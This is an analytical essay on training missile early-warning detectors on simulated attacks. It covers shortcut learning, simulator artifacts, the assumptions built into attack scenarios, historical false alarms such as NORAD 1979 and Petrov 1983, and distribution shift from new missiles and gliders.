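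Feature alignment can do harm in that situation. Suppose half of the simulated recordings show an attack and none of the real ones do. If the alignment succeeds completely, both sets produce the same mix of features and therefore the same mix of outputs. A model that correctly flags half of the simulated recordings would then also falsely flag half of the real ones. Developers can avoid this by aligning only the simulated recordings without attacks with the real ones. That would correct errors in the simulated clouds and camera, but not in the simulated missiles.

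Developers can still use domain randomization and adversarial training, because neither requires real attacks. They can also insert simulated missiles into real backgrounds. Heslinga and colleagues report the closest public test of this design, in which a team at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a network to find unexploded bombs on the seabed using sonar. The training data were about 1,000 simulated views of two dummy bombs and several hundred real recordings of harmless clutter. The team then tested the network on 87 real images of the dummies and 153 of clutter.

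The network did almost as well on the real dummies as on simulated ones when it was given the data as pictures of the seabed. It did much worse on the real dummies when it was given the same data as charts of echo strength by frequency and angle. The pictures were less noisy, which may explain the difference. This is good evidence that a detector can work without real targets in its training set. However, the dummies were simple aluminium cylinders whose design TNO knew, and the team needed real images of them to find out which form of the data to trust.

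In a second sonar experiment, this time entirely simulated, models did worst in sea conditions they hadn't been trained on. They improved after the team trained them further on simulated targets placed in those conditions. Warning crews could likewise retrain their models on simulated attacks placed in each season's clouds, or after the launch of a new satellite, without waiting for a real attack.

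A network trained on images with inserted targets might learn to spot the edges of the insertion instead of the target. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) tested for this in radar images by also inserting simulated houses and trees, and found that the detectors did not depend on such traces. The detectors were almost 90 percent accurate on real measurements, although the researchers had made some of the test scenes by placing real vehicles in real backgrounds.

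### Real targets in every test

In all of these experiments, the researchers could confirm success only because they had real examples of the target. In the ship study, all three versions of the detector did well on simulated images, but on real video one scored 0.42 and another 0.96. Without the video, the team would have had no good reason to prefer the third version, or even to look for it.

Researchers also based many designs partly on the real data on which they then reported their results. In the 2026 radar study, Camus and colleagues chose how densely the simulator traces radar rays by weighing computing time against accuracy on the MSTAR images. This choice hardly affected the score. But the group has developed its methods using the same collection since at least 2022, and many such small choices can make the final score higher than the model would achieve on new targets.

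One check in the 2025 paper avoids the problem, because the people who produced the simulated data and trained the networks never saw the test images. Those images came from a different radar and showed different targets. The paper describes the results as similar to those on MSTAR but gives no figures. It concludes that real measurements of a target seem more useful for adjusting the simulation and validating the model than for training it.

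Developers of a launch detector could follow this advice by keeping some test launches out of the training data. For a raid, they would have to choose between designs based on how well each one scored on simulated attacks.

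## How can a model learn the simulator instead of the missile?

Developers who choose a detector by its score on simulated attacks may get one that recognises the simulation instead of the missile. Training reinforces any feature that separates "attack" from "no attack", whether or not the feature belongs to the missile. If the noise in every simulated attack is slightly too clean, a model can get every label right from the noise alone. A pattern like this, which appears in the simulator's output but not in the real world, is called a simulator artifact.

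Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem.

A simple model shows how a shortcut can crowd out the intended feature. Suppose the model adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum into a score p between 0 and 1. With the usual measure of error, each training example changes a feature's weight in proportion to

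(y − p) × x

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, and x is the feature's value. At the start p is about 0.5, so for an attack the first factor is 0.5. Once an artifact alone has pushed p up to 0.999, the factor is 0.001, and the weight on the plume grows 500 times more slowly. Plumes vary in brightness and clouds can hide them, but an artifact may be identical in every simulated frame, so the model often learns the artifact first.

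How much a model relies on shortcuts also depends on the type of network and the training settings. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared three types of network on four standard image collections and found that vision transformers, a newer type, relied on shortcuts the most. All three types relied on them more when training made larger adjustments at each step.

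### Where the artifacts come from

A model can learn to rely on differences in noise between simulated and real images. Fernandez's real camera frames, for example, had faint stripes that were missing from the frames made with ASSET's older camera model. A simulated camera may also lack dead pixels and the bright specks that cosmic rays leave on a real detector.

Pasting a simulated plume into a real image creates other artifacts. If the program leaves out the telescope's blur or the plume's own photon noise, the plume has sharper edges or steadier pixels than its surroundings.

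If all the simulated attacks take place over the same 20 cloud images, and the examples without an attack use other images, a model can memorise those 20 images instead of learning to recognise a missile. If the simulator leaves out the satellite's vibration, its tracks are also smoother than real ones, and a model that has learned to look for perfectly smooth tracks could reject a real missile. Scripted attacks can add other patterns, such as a fixed launch order.

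Generative models produce artifacts of their own. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added such artifacts to real photographs and trained classifiers on the result. Any amount of artifacts lowered accuracy at telling aircraft types apart, while accuracy on broader categories hardly fell until the artifacts were strong. Telling a warhead from a decoy also requires a fine distinction, so it may be similarly sensitive to artifacts.

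### Simulated attacks and real peacetime

The most dangerous artifact arises when the two classes come from different sources. Because there are no real attacks to train on, an obvious training set combines real peacetime frames with simulated attacks. Every consistent difference between how the simulator and the sensor produce images then predicts the label perfectly.

Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 real frames with no attack and 10,000 simulated frames of an attack, and hold back another 1,000 of each for testing. All the real frames have faint stripes, and none of the simulated ones do. A model that reports an attack whenever the stripes are missing gets all 2,000 test frames right.

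In use, every frame comes from the real camera and has stripes, so the model always reports "no attack" and would miss every missile in a real attack. Years of peacetime operation without a false alarm would look like further evidence that the model works.

A model can fail in this way even if it has learned what a plume looks like. Suppose a plume adds 3 to the sum that determines the score and its absence subtracts 3, while missing stripes add 6 and visible stripes subtract 6. A simulated attack has a plume and no stripes, so its sum is 9 and its score is 0.9999. A real attack has both, so its sum is −3 and its score is about 0.05, far below an alarm threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.01 would catch it without raising false alarms, because real peacetime frames score about 0.0001. But the developers would have no reason to lower the threshold, because the model already has a perfect test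 result.

A few real launches in the test set would expose the problem if the developers scored them separately. With 20 test launches added, the model would still get 2,000 of 2,020 frames right, or 99 percent, but miss all 20 launches.

Researchers have documented this failure in ordinary photographs. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that learned categories in stages, training each time on real photographs of the new categories and generated images of the old ones. It then assigned most real photographs of the old categories to the newest ones. It was still accurate when it had to choose only among categories from the same stage. It had learned what the objects looked like, but whether an image was real or generated affected its choice more.

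The paper's remedy was to generate images of the new categories as well, so that the researchers had real and generated examples of the same things. From these pairs they could estimate the directions in which the features of the two kinds of image differ. For a single direction u of length 1, the correction replaces a feature list z with

z − γ(u · z)u

where γ sets how much of the difference to remove. On four image collections, the corrected system beat other methods that keep no real images of old categories.

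Developers of a warning model could likewise simulate peacetime recordings, compare them with real ones, and remove the difference from all their data. Like feature alignment on peacetime recordings, this could correct stripes and other camera noise but not artifacts in the simulated missile.

### Radar vehicles and the grass around them

Shortcuts also occur in real data. The best-known military example is MSTAR, the radar image collection that Camus and colleagues used to test their simulation-trained networks. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) erased the central 96×96 pixels of each 128×128 image, removing the vehicle and leaving a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time.

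Shaya ran the same experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that the networks identified correctly.

| Part of the image used | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
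| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first two columns show that the background contains information about the vehicle type, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The last column is better evidence that it does. In new scenes, accuracy was eight points higher without the background, so the background must have been misleading the network. Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images identified 79 percent of the MSTAR vehicles after they had been erased from the images, six points more than a network first trained on photographs.

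Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on the background of whole MSTAR images. They divided each image into target (T), radar shadow (S) and background clutter (C), and calculated a Shapley value for each region. This is the region's average contribution to the network's score over every order in which one could add the regions. For clutter it is

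φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

where v is the score for the correct vehicle when the regions in brackets keep their original pixels and noise replaces the rest. Clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total contribution, and in four of the eight networks it counted for more than the vehicle.

All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. For each vehicle type, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness is similar in the training and test images, so a network can use it to identify the vehicle. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, clutter contributed less, but large networks still relied on the ground's texture.

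Networks trained only on simulated vehicles can't have learned which real vehicle stood on which patch of grass. This shortcut therefore can't explain the 87 percent that Camus and colleagues reached on MSTAR, which makes their result more credible. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) also found that models trained on generated photographs relied on backgrounds no more than a leading model trained on real photographs did.

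Another of Shaya's experiments suggests a risk in having real training data for only some classes. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the radar's test angle, the network's accuracy was 22 percent. When only a few types lacked images at the test angle, accuracy for those types fell to 9 percent, and the network mistook most of them for the better-covered types. A model trained on real peacetime recordings and simulated attacks might likewise mistake real attacks for "no attack".

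### Hospital X-rays and the tank story

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted that many of the training sets took positive and negative cases from different sources. They rebuilt one such set from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did very well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

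To find out what the networks had learned, the team mapped which pixels affected the output most. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image shifted the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, and simpler networks were no better.

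The team also trained networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, and these networks did badly on the other data set too. A developer who takes both classes from one satellite could have the same problem if the recordings come from different years or were processed with different software.

A more famous example probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the tanks and the weather, and finds no original source for any of them. It traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own recollection, suggested that a network might have learned brightness instead of tanks. There is no evidence that he was right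 about that network.

### Checks and their blind spots

One check reuses the second model that estimates the distance between simulated and real data. If that model can tell the two apart, the simulator has artifacts. Developers can run this check only on peacetime frames, so it misses artifacts in the simulated missile. It can also raise needless concern, because the detector may not use a difference that the second model finds. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports such a case in synthetic data for training language models. A more specific version trains a separate model for each suspected artifact, so it can find only artifacts that someone has thought of. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for sharpness and contrast in COVID-19 X-rays and found both shortcuts in one public collection but in none of three others.

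Masking the target is a more direct test. If a model still reports an attack after engineers remove every missile from a simulated scene, it is using something else. Erasing pixels leaves a hole that could be a clue, but engineers can avoid this by rendering the same scene again without missiles. The test cannot show whether the model relies on flaws in the simulated missile, such as a plume with unnaturally sharp edges or a track that is too smooth, because those disappear along with the missile.

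Developers can also test the model on attacks from a second simulator not used in training. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the model learned the first simulator's artifacts. A good score is less informative, because both simulators may use the same physical approximations or the same wrong estimate of a foreign missile's motor. DeGrave and colleagues warn of a similar problem with X-rays, where some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over from one data set to the other.

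Adding the second simulator's attacks to the training set may not help if all the peacetime frames are still real. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that detectors of generated images become more effective when trained on more types of generator. A warning model trained on several simulators might likewise become better at recognising simulations in general.

Inserting simulated missiles into real backgrounds removes most differences in clouds and camera noise between the missile and non-missile examples, since both then use real frames. Engineers can also insert harmless objects by the same method, as in the hybrid radar study, to keep the model from learning the traces of insertion. But the missile's brightness and motion still come from the simulator, and the model may depend on errors in either.

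No test that uses only simulated data can rule out a shortcut. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that if some real cases lie outside what a generator can produce, a sufficiently flexible type of model can be almost perfect on generated data and wrong about nearly all of those cases. To demonstrate this, they deliberately built an image classifier with an error rate of 0.5 percent on generated images and 99.25 percent on real ones. The gap was much smaller in networks they trained in the ordinary way, and those with lower errors on generated images tended to have lower errors on real ones. This is reassuring for models trained only on simulated data, but less so for a model trained on simulated attacks and real peacetime data, because that model can predict every training label just by telling simulated data from real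 data.

### Attribution maps and less realistic vehicles

An attribution map, like the ones in the X-ray study, marks the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. It can show that a model relies on a corner of the frame where there is no missile. But it doesn't identify which feature in the marked area the model uses. If a plume covers one pixel, the map will highlight that pixel whether the model has learned the plume's changing brightness or an artifact of pasting. Stripes across the whole frame may not stand out on the map.

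In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), Mital, Malzard and colleagues used such maps to decide how to change simulated vehicles. They had 9,000 real night-time infrared images of eight vehicle types, seen from the front and back, and wanted to recognise the same types from the side. A detector trained on the real images alone reached a mean average precision of 0.900. Adding 9,000 images from a video-game engine, including side views, raised it to 0.946.

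The detector still mistook a civilian SUV for an armoured personnel carrier 57 times. The maps showed that it was relying on the SUV's hot bonnet, which resembled the carrier's exhaust, and ignoring the rest of the body. The simulated SUV was shinier than the real one, so the team made its surface duller, and these mistakes fell to 24.

The detector also confused the hot engine of an anti-aircraft vehicle with the carrier's exhaust. This time the team made the simulation less realistic by darkening the engine, so that the detector would depend less on a hot spot both vehicles shared. Each change alone raised precision to 0.957, and the two together raised it to 0.961. These gains are small, and they may be somewhat overstated because the team based the maps on real images from the test set.

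The result still suggests that engineers should not judge a simulated plume only by how real it looks. They could apply the method to false alarms, since they have real recordings of the sunlit clouds and fires that cause them. If a map showed that a model confused fires with plumes because both brighten suddenly, they could add simulated plumes that brighten more slowly, so that the model would rely more on other features, such as motion. They could then test the new model on real fires, but they would also need real launches to check that it had not become worse at detecting missiles.

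## Who decides what a simulated attack looks like?

Military planners and intelligence analysts decide what a simulated attack looks like, because physics doesn't determine it. They write scenarios, which are scripts that specify who fires what, from where, at what target and in what order. Training a model on these scripts also gives it the planners' beliefs about how a nuclear war would begin. Those beliefs act as a prior, the statistical term for a belief held before seeing the evidence. If 95 percent of the scripted attacks are massive, the model learns that nuclear attacks are nearly always massive.

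### What a script fixes

Planners have to choose whether a simulated attack comes as a surprise or grows out of a crisis. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American nuclear exercises generally follow one pattern: tensions rise, forces go on higher alert, extra staff join the crews, and missiles are launched only at the end. A model trained on such scripts, with alert levels included alongside sensor data, would learn to discount a launch when alert levels are low. The article, by a naval officer and an Energy Department scientist, argues that the military neglects surprise attacks. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's history of American false alarms, describes a surprise attack during the Cold War as a remote possibility and a war growing out of a confrontation as more likely. The two views are compatible, because an unlikely attack can still deserve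 more practice.

The script also sets which areas launch first. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), points out that missiles from submarines could arrive sooner than intercontinental ones and destroy much of the warning system on the ground. Planners might therefore have submarines fire first in every script. The model could then give a low score to an attack in which submarines fire last or not at all.

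Another choice is whether the simulated enemy first attacks the warning system, for example by hacking its computers or disabling its satellites. In June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD caused displays at other command posts to show attacks that did not exist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs how the missile counts jumped, from 2 to 200 within 18 seconds on one display, and later to 2,020. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported that crews dismissed the data partly because it didn't follow any pattern they would expect from a real attack. The senators then asked whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. If corrupted data appears in a library only among the false alarms, a model trained on it will learn that corruption means "no attack", and an enemy could exploit this.

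Planners also choose the number of attackers. If every scripted attack comes from a single state, a model may classify simultaneous launches from two states as tests that happen to coincide.

### One small raid, two libraries

Suppose a warning system reports six missiles. How strongly this suggests an attack depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how common such a report is among attacks divided by how common it is among false alarms. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior odds:

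odds of attack after the report = odds before the report × P(report | attack) / P(report | false alarm)

Suppose 80 percent of false alarms involve fewer than ten missiles, but only 5 percent of simulated attacks do. A report of fewer than ten missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, which is evidence against an attack by 16 to 1. If the planners instead use fewer than ten missiles in 40 percent of the simulated attacks, the ratio is 0.5, and the same report is evidence against an attack by only 2 to 1.

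A trained model in effect learns this by counting examples. With 10,000 simulated attacks and 10,000 false alarms, the first library contains 500 small attacks and 8,000 small false alarms. A model given only the size of the raid would learn to score a small one at 500 / 8,500, or about 0.06. With the second library, the score would be 4,000 / 12,000, or about 0.33.

Suppose the plumes also have a brightness pattern that is 20 times as common in attacks as in false alarms, whatever the size of the raid. The first model's score rises to 0.56 and the second's to 0.91, so only the second exceeds an alarm threshold of 0.8. It would also exceed the threshold whenever a small false alarm showed the same pattern, so the model trained on the second library catches more small attacks but also raises more false alarms.

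The choice of library matters most when the sensor evidence is ambiguous. If the plume pattern were 10,000 times as common in attacks, both models would score above 0.99.

The 80 percent for false alarms is also an assumption, but developers can check it against records. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, lists five serious false alerts between October 1979 and June 1980. Only two of the five, a falling rocket body and four missiles that a Soviet crew fired in training, involved fewer than ten objects. Using that 40 percent would double the first library's likelihood ratio to 0.125. Everyday alarms probably involve fewer objects, so the right figure depends on which alarms reach the model.

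The next three cases show people and machines relying on assumptions of this kind. None of them involved a trained model.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House. A test attack scenario had entered the live warning display, and the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

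The scenario was convincing because it showed what American planners expected. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Accounts of its size differ. Brown mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while a later National Security Archive summary gives a total of 1,400 missiles. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, writes in his memoir that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard of 250 missiles in one phone call and 2,200 in the next. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

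By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. According to Brown's memo, staff at the bomber command and the Pentagon saw within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally but detecting no missiles. A conference of senior officers took less than six minutes to conclude that the attack was not real. Brown was reassured that people had overridden a computer's mistake.

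Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's new computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO reports that NORAD then built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep simulated attacks off the live system.

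A model trained on similar scenarios would probably have scored the display's data close to 1, because the data matched its training examples, while a model that received its data directly from the satellites would have had no missiles to score. The incident is therefore little evidence of how accurate a learned detector would be, but it shows why the detector needs a data source that a simulation cannot reach. It also shows that experienced crews can find a simulated attack realistic even when there is no evidence that a real one would look like it. Developers who use archives from that night also need to know that NORAD's outgoing messages contain a simulated attack, or they may mislabel those messages.

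### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where he checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new infrared satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes what probably happened. A satellite almost 32,000 kilometres up was watching American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally limited the reflected sunlight reaching it. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up, and high clouds over Montana may have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The system reported one launch, then four more.

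Russia Matters recounts that Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles because he had heard in many briefings that an American nuclear attack would be massive. According to RFE/RL, he also doubted it because he did not entirely trust the newly installed system and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Forden and colleagues write that he then took no action, but according to the Sun Journal, he called his superiors to report a false alarm.

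Petrov's argument about numbers works like the first library in the example. He believed that small attacks were very rare, so he took a report of one as strong evidence of a false alarm. A model trained only on massive attacks might have reached the same correct conclusion for the same reason. But if the United States had begun a war with five missiles, for instance to destroy command centres, this reasoning would have led to a real attack being dismissed. Petrov's correct dismissal of one false alarm does not show that the prior was right, because it provides no information about how common small attacks are.

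Petrov's other two reasons did not depend on his beliefs about American war plans, but a model that received only satellite images could not have used them. It might also have had no example of the reflection to learn from, since the alignment that caused it may have been the first of its kind since the satellites became operational, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

### RYAN and its indicators

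The KGB's VRYAN program, also known as RYAN, dealt with strategic warning, where there is no plume to detect. Its name comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. From 1981 the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs that Western governments were preparing such an attack, such as lights on late in ministries and unusual blood drives.

The best public description of the computer model comes from a secret report that an American intelligence advisory board wrote in 1990. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) recounts the report's release after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive. According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, which Soviet analysts had chosen from the factors they considered decisive in the Second World War. The model set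 American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. In 1984 the score was 45.

The weights were thus a prior about how a nuclear war would begin, based on a war that began without nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues noted that the inputs were also slanted towards what the leaders already believed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe.

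False reports can greatly inflate a program's estimate of the odds of an attack. Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of cases when a state is preparing an attack and in 10 percent when it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Suppose officers also report the sign in half of the cases when it is absent. Reports then arrive in 90 percent of attack cases and 55 percent of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a report is only about 1.6. If the program still uses 8 and multiplies the ratios for five such signs, it raises its estimated odds of an attack by a factor of about 33,000. The correct factor is about 12 if the officers' errors are independent, but they are not independent if all the officers follow the same instructions from Moscow.

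RYAN failed with weights that the analysts chose by hand, and a learning algorithm might have chosen better ones. But an algorithm would have needed labelled examples of states preparing a nuclear attack, and planners would have had to invent those too. Retraining on newer reports would not have helped, since the same officers wrote them. It is uncertain how much the program affected Soviet decisions. The National Security Archive (2014) notes that some scholars doubt there was a genuine Soviet war scare in 1983.

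### Cementing assumptions about the next war

In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) accept that synthetic data are the only realistic way to train a model for a future war. But they warn that the military producing the data has its own ideas about the enemy, and that training will cement those ideas in the model.

They explain that a classifier gives each new case the label of the training examples it most resembles. If an enemy adopts a strategy unlike any in the training data, the classifier still has to choose one of the labels it knows, so it will mistake the new strategy for something else, possibly with high confidence.

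More detail in the simulation does not solve this. Simpson and colleagues argue that a very detailed simulation is hard to validate and trains a model that is reliable only in a narrow set of situations. A more abstract simulation covers more situations but depends more on its makers' assumptions. Simpson and colleagues quote a 2020 RAND study led by Li Ang Zhang, which warns that where simulations "do not even have physics to fall back on", the trained algorithms may be "effectively useless".

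Zhang's remark is about strategic decisions, and it applies to some parts of attack warning more than others. Physics constrains what a simulated plume looks like. It constrains the order and size of a raid very little, although missile ranges, flight times and the number of launchers rule out some scripts, and it does not constrain an attacker's reason for starting a war. Simpson and colleagues present an argument without experiments, so their paper does not show how large the effect would be in any particular model. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of human crews. If a military assumes that an attack could come at any minute, this assumption will dominate its procedures and its officers' judgement, whether or not the technology is AI.

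### Hostile writers and wide sampling

Simpson and colleagues propose a "chaos team" that invents extreme scenarios to make the model fail. Developers would then find out why it failed and retrain it. A second AI system could also invent the scenarios, with a reward for each one that makes the model fail. War on the Rocks proposes something similar for human crews, who would face surprise attacks, hacking and false information from a team that does not follow the usual script.

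Such a team can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. But a program that searches for failures can only combine what the simulator can represent. If that doesn't include attacks on the satellites, the program will never find one. Retraining on the team's scenarios also changes the mix of attacks in the library. If most of the scenarios are small raids, the share of small attacks may rise from 5 to 40 percent even though nobody decided that small attacks are more likely, and the model will raise more false alarms.

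Planners still have to make a choice if they sample every kind of attack widely, because there is no neutral way to do it. Suppose they allow raids of 1 to 1,000 missiles. They could make every number equally likely, or they could give equal weight to each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000). Both methods seem impartial. The table compares them with the two earlier libraries, again assuming that 80 percent of false alarms are small.

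| How planners choose the size of a raid | Attacks with fewer than ten missiles | Likelihood ratio for a small raid |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly massive attacks | 5 percent | 0.0625 |
| Many limited attacks | 40 percent | 0.5 |
| Every number equally likely | 0.9 percent | 0.011 |
| Every tenfold range equally likely | 33 percent | 0.42 |

The two impartial methods differ by a factor of 37, which is a larger gap than the one between the two sets of planners. Wide sampling still helps because it gives the model some examples of every kind of attack, but those examples don't indicate how common each kind is.

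Language models can write large numbers of scenarios cheaply, and researchers have also had them play leaders in war games. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in almost every game. Such games could suggest sequences of events that planners had not considered. But how often events occur in the games is poor evidence about real states, because the models were trained on what people have written about nuclear war, including the work of the strategists whose assumptions are in question. A developer who copied those frequencies into a scenario library would make limited nuclear attacks common in it, and a detector trained on that library would treat small raids as stronger evidence of an attack.

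### Separate results for each kind of attack

Developers can at least show how much a test result depends on the mix. A model that misses 1 percent of large simulated attacks and 60 percent of small ones would have an overall miss rate of about 4 percent on the first library and about 25 percent on the second. If developers report the rates for large and small attacks separately, planners can't hide the weakness, even by accident, by writing few small attacks.

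The number of scenario types grows quickly. Two kinds of timing, three sizes of raid, six launch areas, four kinds of preliminary attack and three combinations of attackers make 432 types. Testing each on 300 simulated attacks takes about 130,000 runs, which is feasible with a fast simulator, but the results cover only the types that somebody thought to include.

Developers could also train a separate version of the model on each of several libraries and show crews all the scores. In the earlier example, crews would see 0.56 and 0.91 for the same six missiles and know that the difference came from the planners' assumptions, not the sensors. This tells crews more than a single score does, but it is hard to use in the few minutes they have. Commanders would also still need a rule for when to sound the alarm. If they sound it whenever any version gives a high score, they will catch more unexpected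 attacks but have more false alarms. If they wait for every version to give a high score, a small attack can go unreported because one group of planners considered it unlikely.

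## What happens when an adversary changes its missiles and decoys?

A detector trained on older missiles will usually detect the launch of a new one, because any large rocket produces a hot plume. It is more likely to misjudge the missile's type, range or number of warheads, and it may mistake an attack for a test. How much a new missile or decoy reduces the detector's accuracy depends on which of the learned patterns it doesn't fit.

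### New inputs, new frequencies, new meanings

Call a sensor recording x and its label y. The training data reflect the probability of each combination of the two, which one can split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The usual classification of distribution shifts, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out, depends on which of these factors changes.

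In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. The sensors deliver different recordings, but the probability that a given recording shows a launch stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A new motor with a dimmer or shorter plume than any in the training set has a similar effect, because its recordings still show launches but the model wasn't trained on any like them.

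In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. A state might launch more satellites, for example, without changing its rockets. Developers can correct for this without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of the classes / old ratio of the classes)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of missile and space launches puts the odds that a new launch is a missile at 4 to 1. If space launches have since become four times as common as missile launches, the correct odds are 1 to 1.

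In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same recording has a new meaning. Russia tests missiles at its Kapustin Yar range and has also fired them at Ukraine from there, so a plume that once meant a test can now mean an attack. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, says in РБК-Україна's *Ігнат пояснив, як розвідка вираховує пуски "Орєшніка" чи "Іскандерів" з Капустиного Яру* that crews can't immediately tell what kind of launch they have detected, and that some alarms turn out to be for imitation launches. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learned model, since the learning procedure can't anticipate arbitrary changes in what the inputs mean.

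One new missile can cause more than one kind of shift. If its motor is so dim that its brightness curve looks like a forest fire's, the training data will contain many similar recordings, all labelled "no launch".

### New missiles and the features they disturb

Faster-burning motors give a satellite less time to observe a missile. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by an American Physical Society panel, compares two North Korean intercontinental missiles. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid propellant for about 289 seconds in two stages, and the newer Hwasong-18 burns solid propellant for about 170 seconds in three. On the panel's timings, modern sensors would first detect the Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch and the Hwasong-18 after about 30. A satellite that looked once every ten seconds, as the old Defense Support Program satellites did, would get about 24 observations of the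 first missile before burnout but only 14 of the second.

A model might also have learned to associate short burns with short-range missiles, because most of the wartime launches in its archive were of short-range missiles. It would then underestimate the Hwasong-18's range. The panel mentions that machine learning might speed up trajectory estimates, but says nobody has quantified the improvement.

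Gliding vehicles make radar tracking, the next stage of the warning chain, harder. Once a missile's motor burns out, its position and velocity fix the path of a coasting warhead, so a model can learn to predict the landing point from a few radar readings. A glider steers within the upper atmosphere, so early readings don't determine where it will land. It also appears on radar later because it flies lower. A ground radar can detect an object 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but the curve of the Earth hides one at 50 kilometres until it is about 800 kilometres away. If a model has learned that a radar track soon follows every real plume, the delay may cause it to classify a real launch as a false alarm. North Korea has tested gliders, though so far only on shorter-range missiles.

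A fractional orbital weapon enters orbit like a satellite and brakes before completing a full circuit. According to the panel, China reportedly tested a system in 2021 that put a glide vehicle on an orbital path. Until the weapon brakes, it has no landing point to predict, and its ascent resembles the space launches labeled harmless in a training archive.

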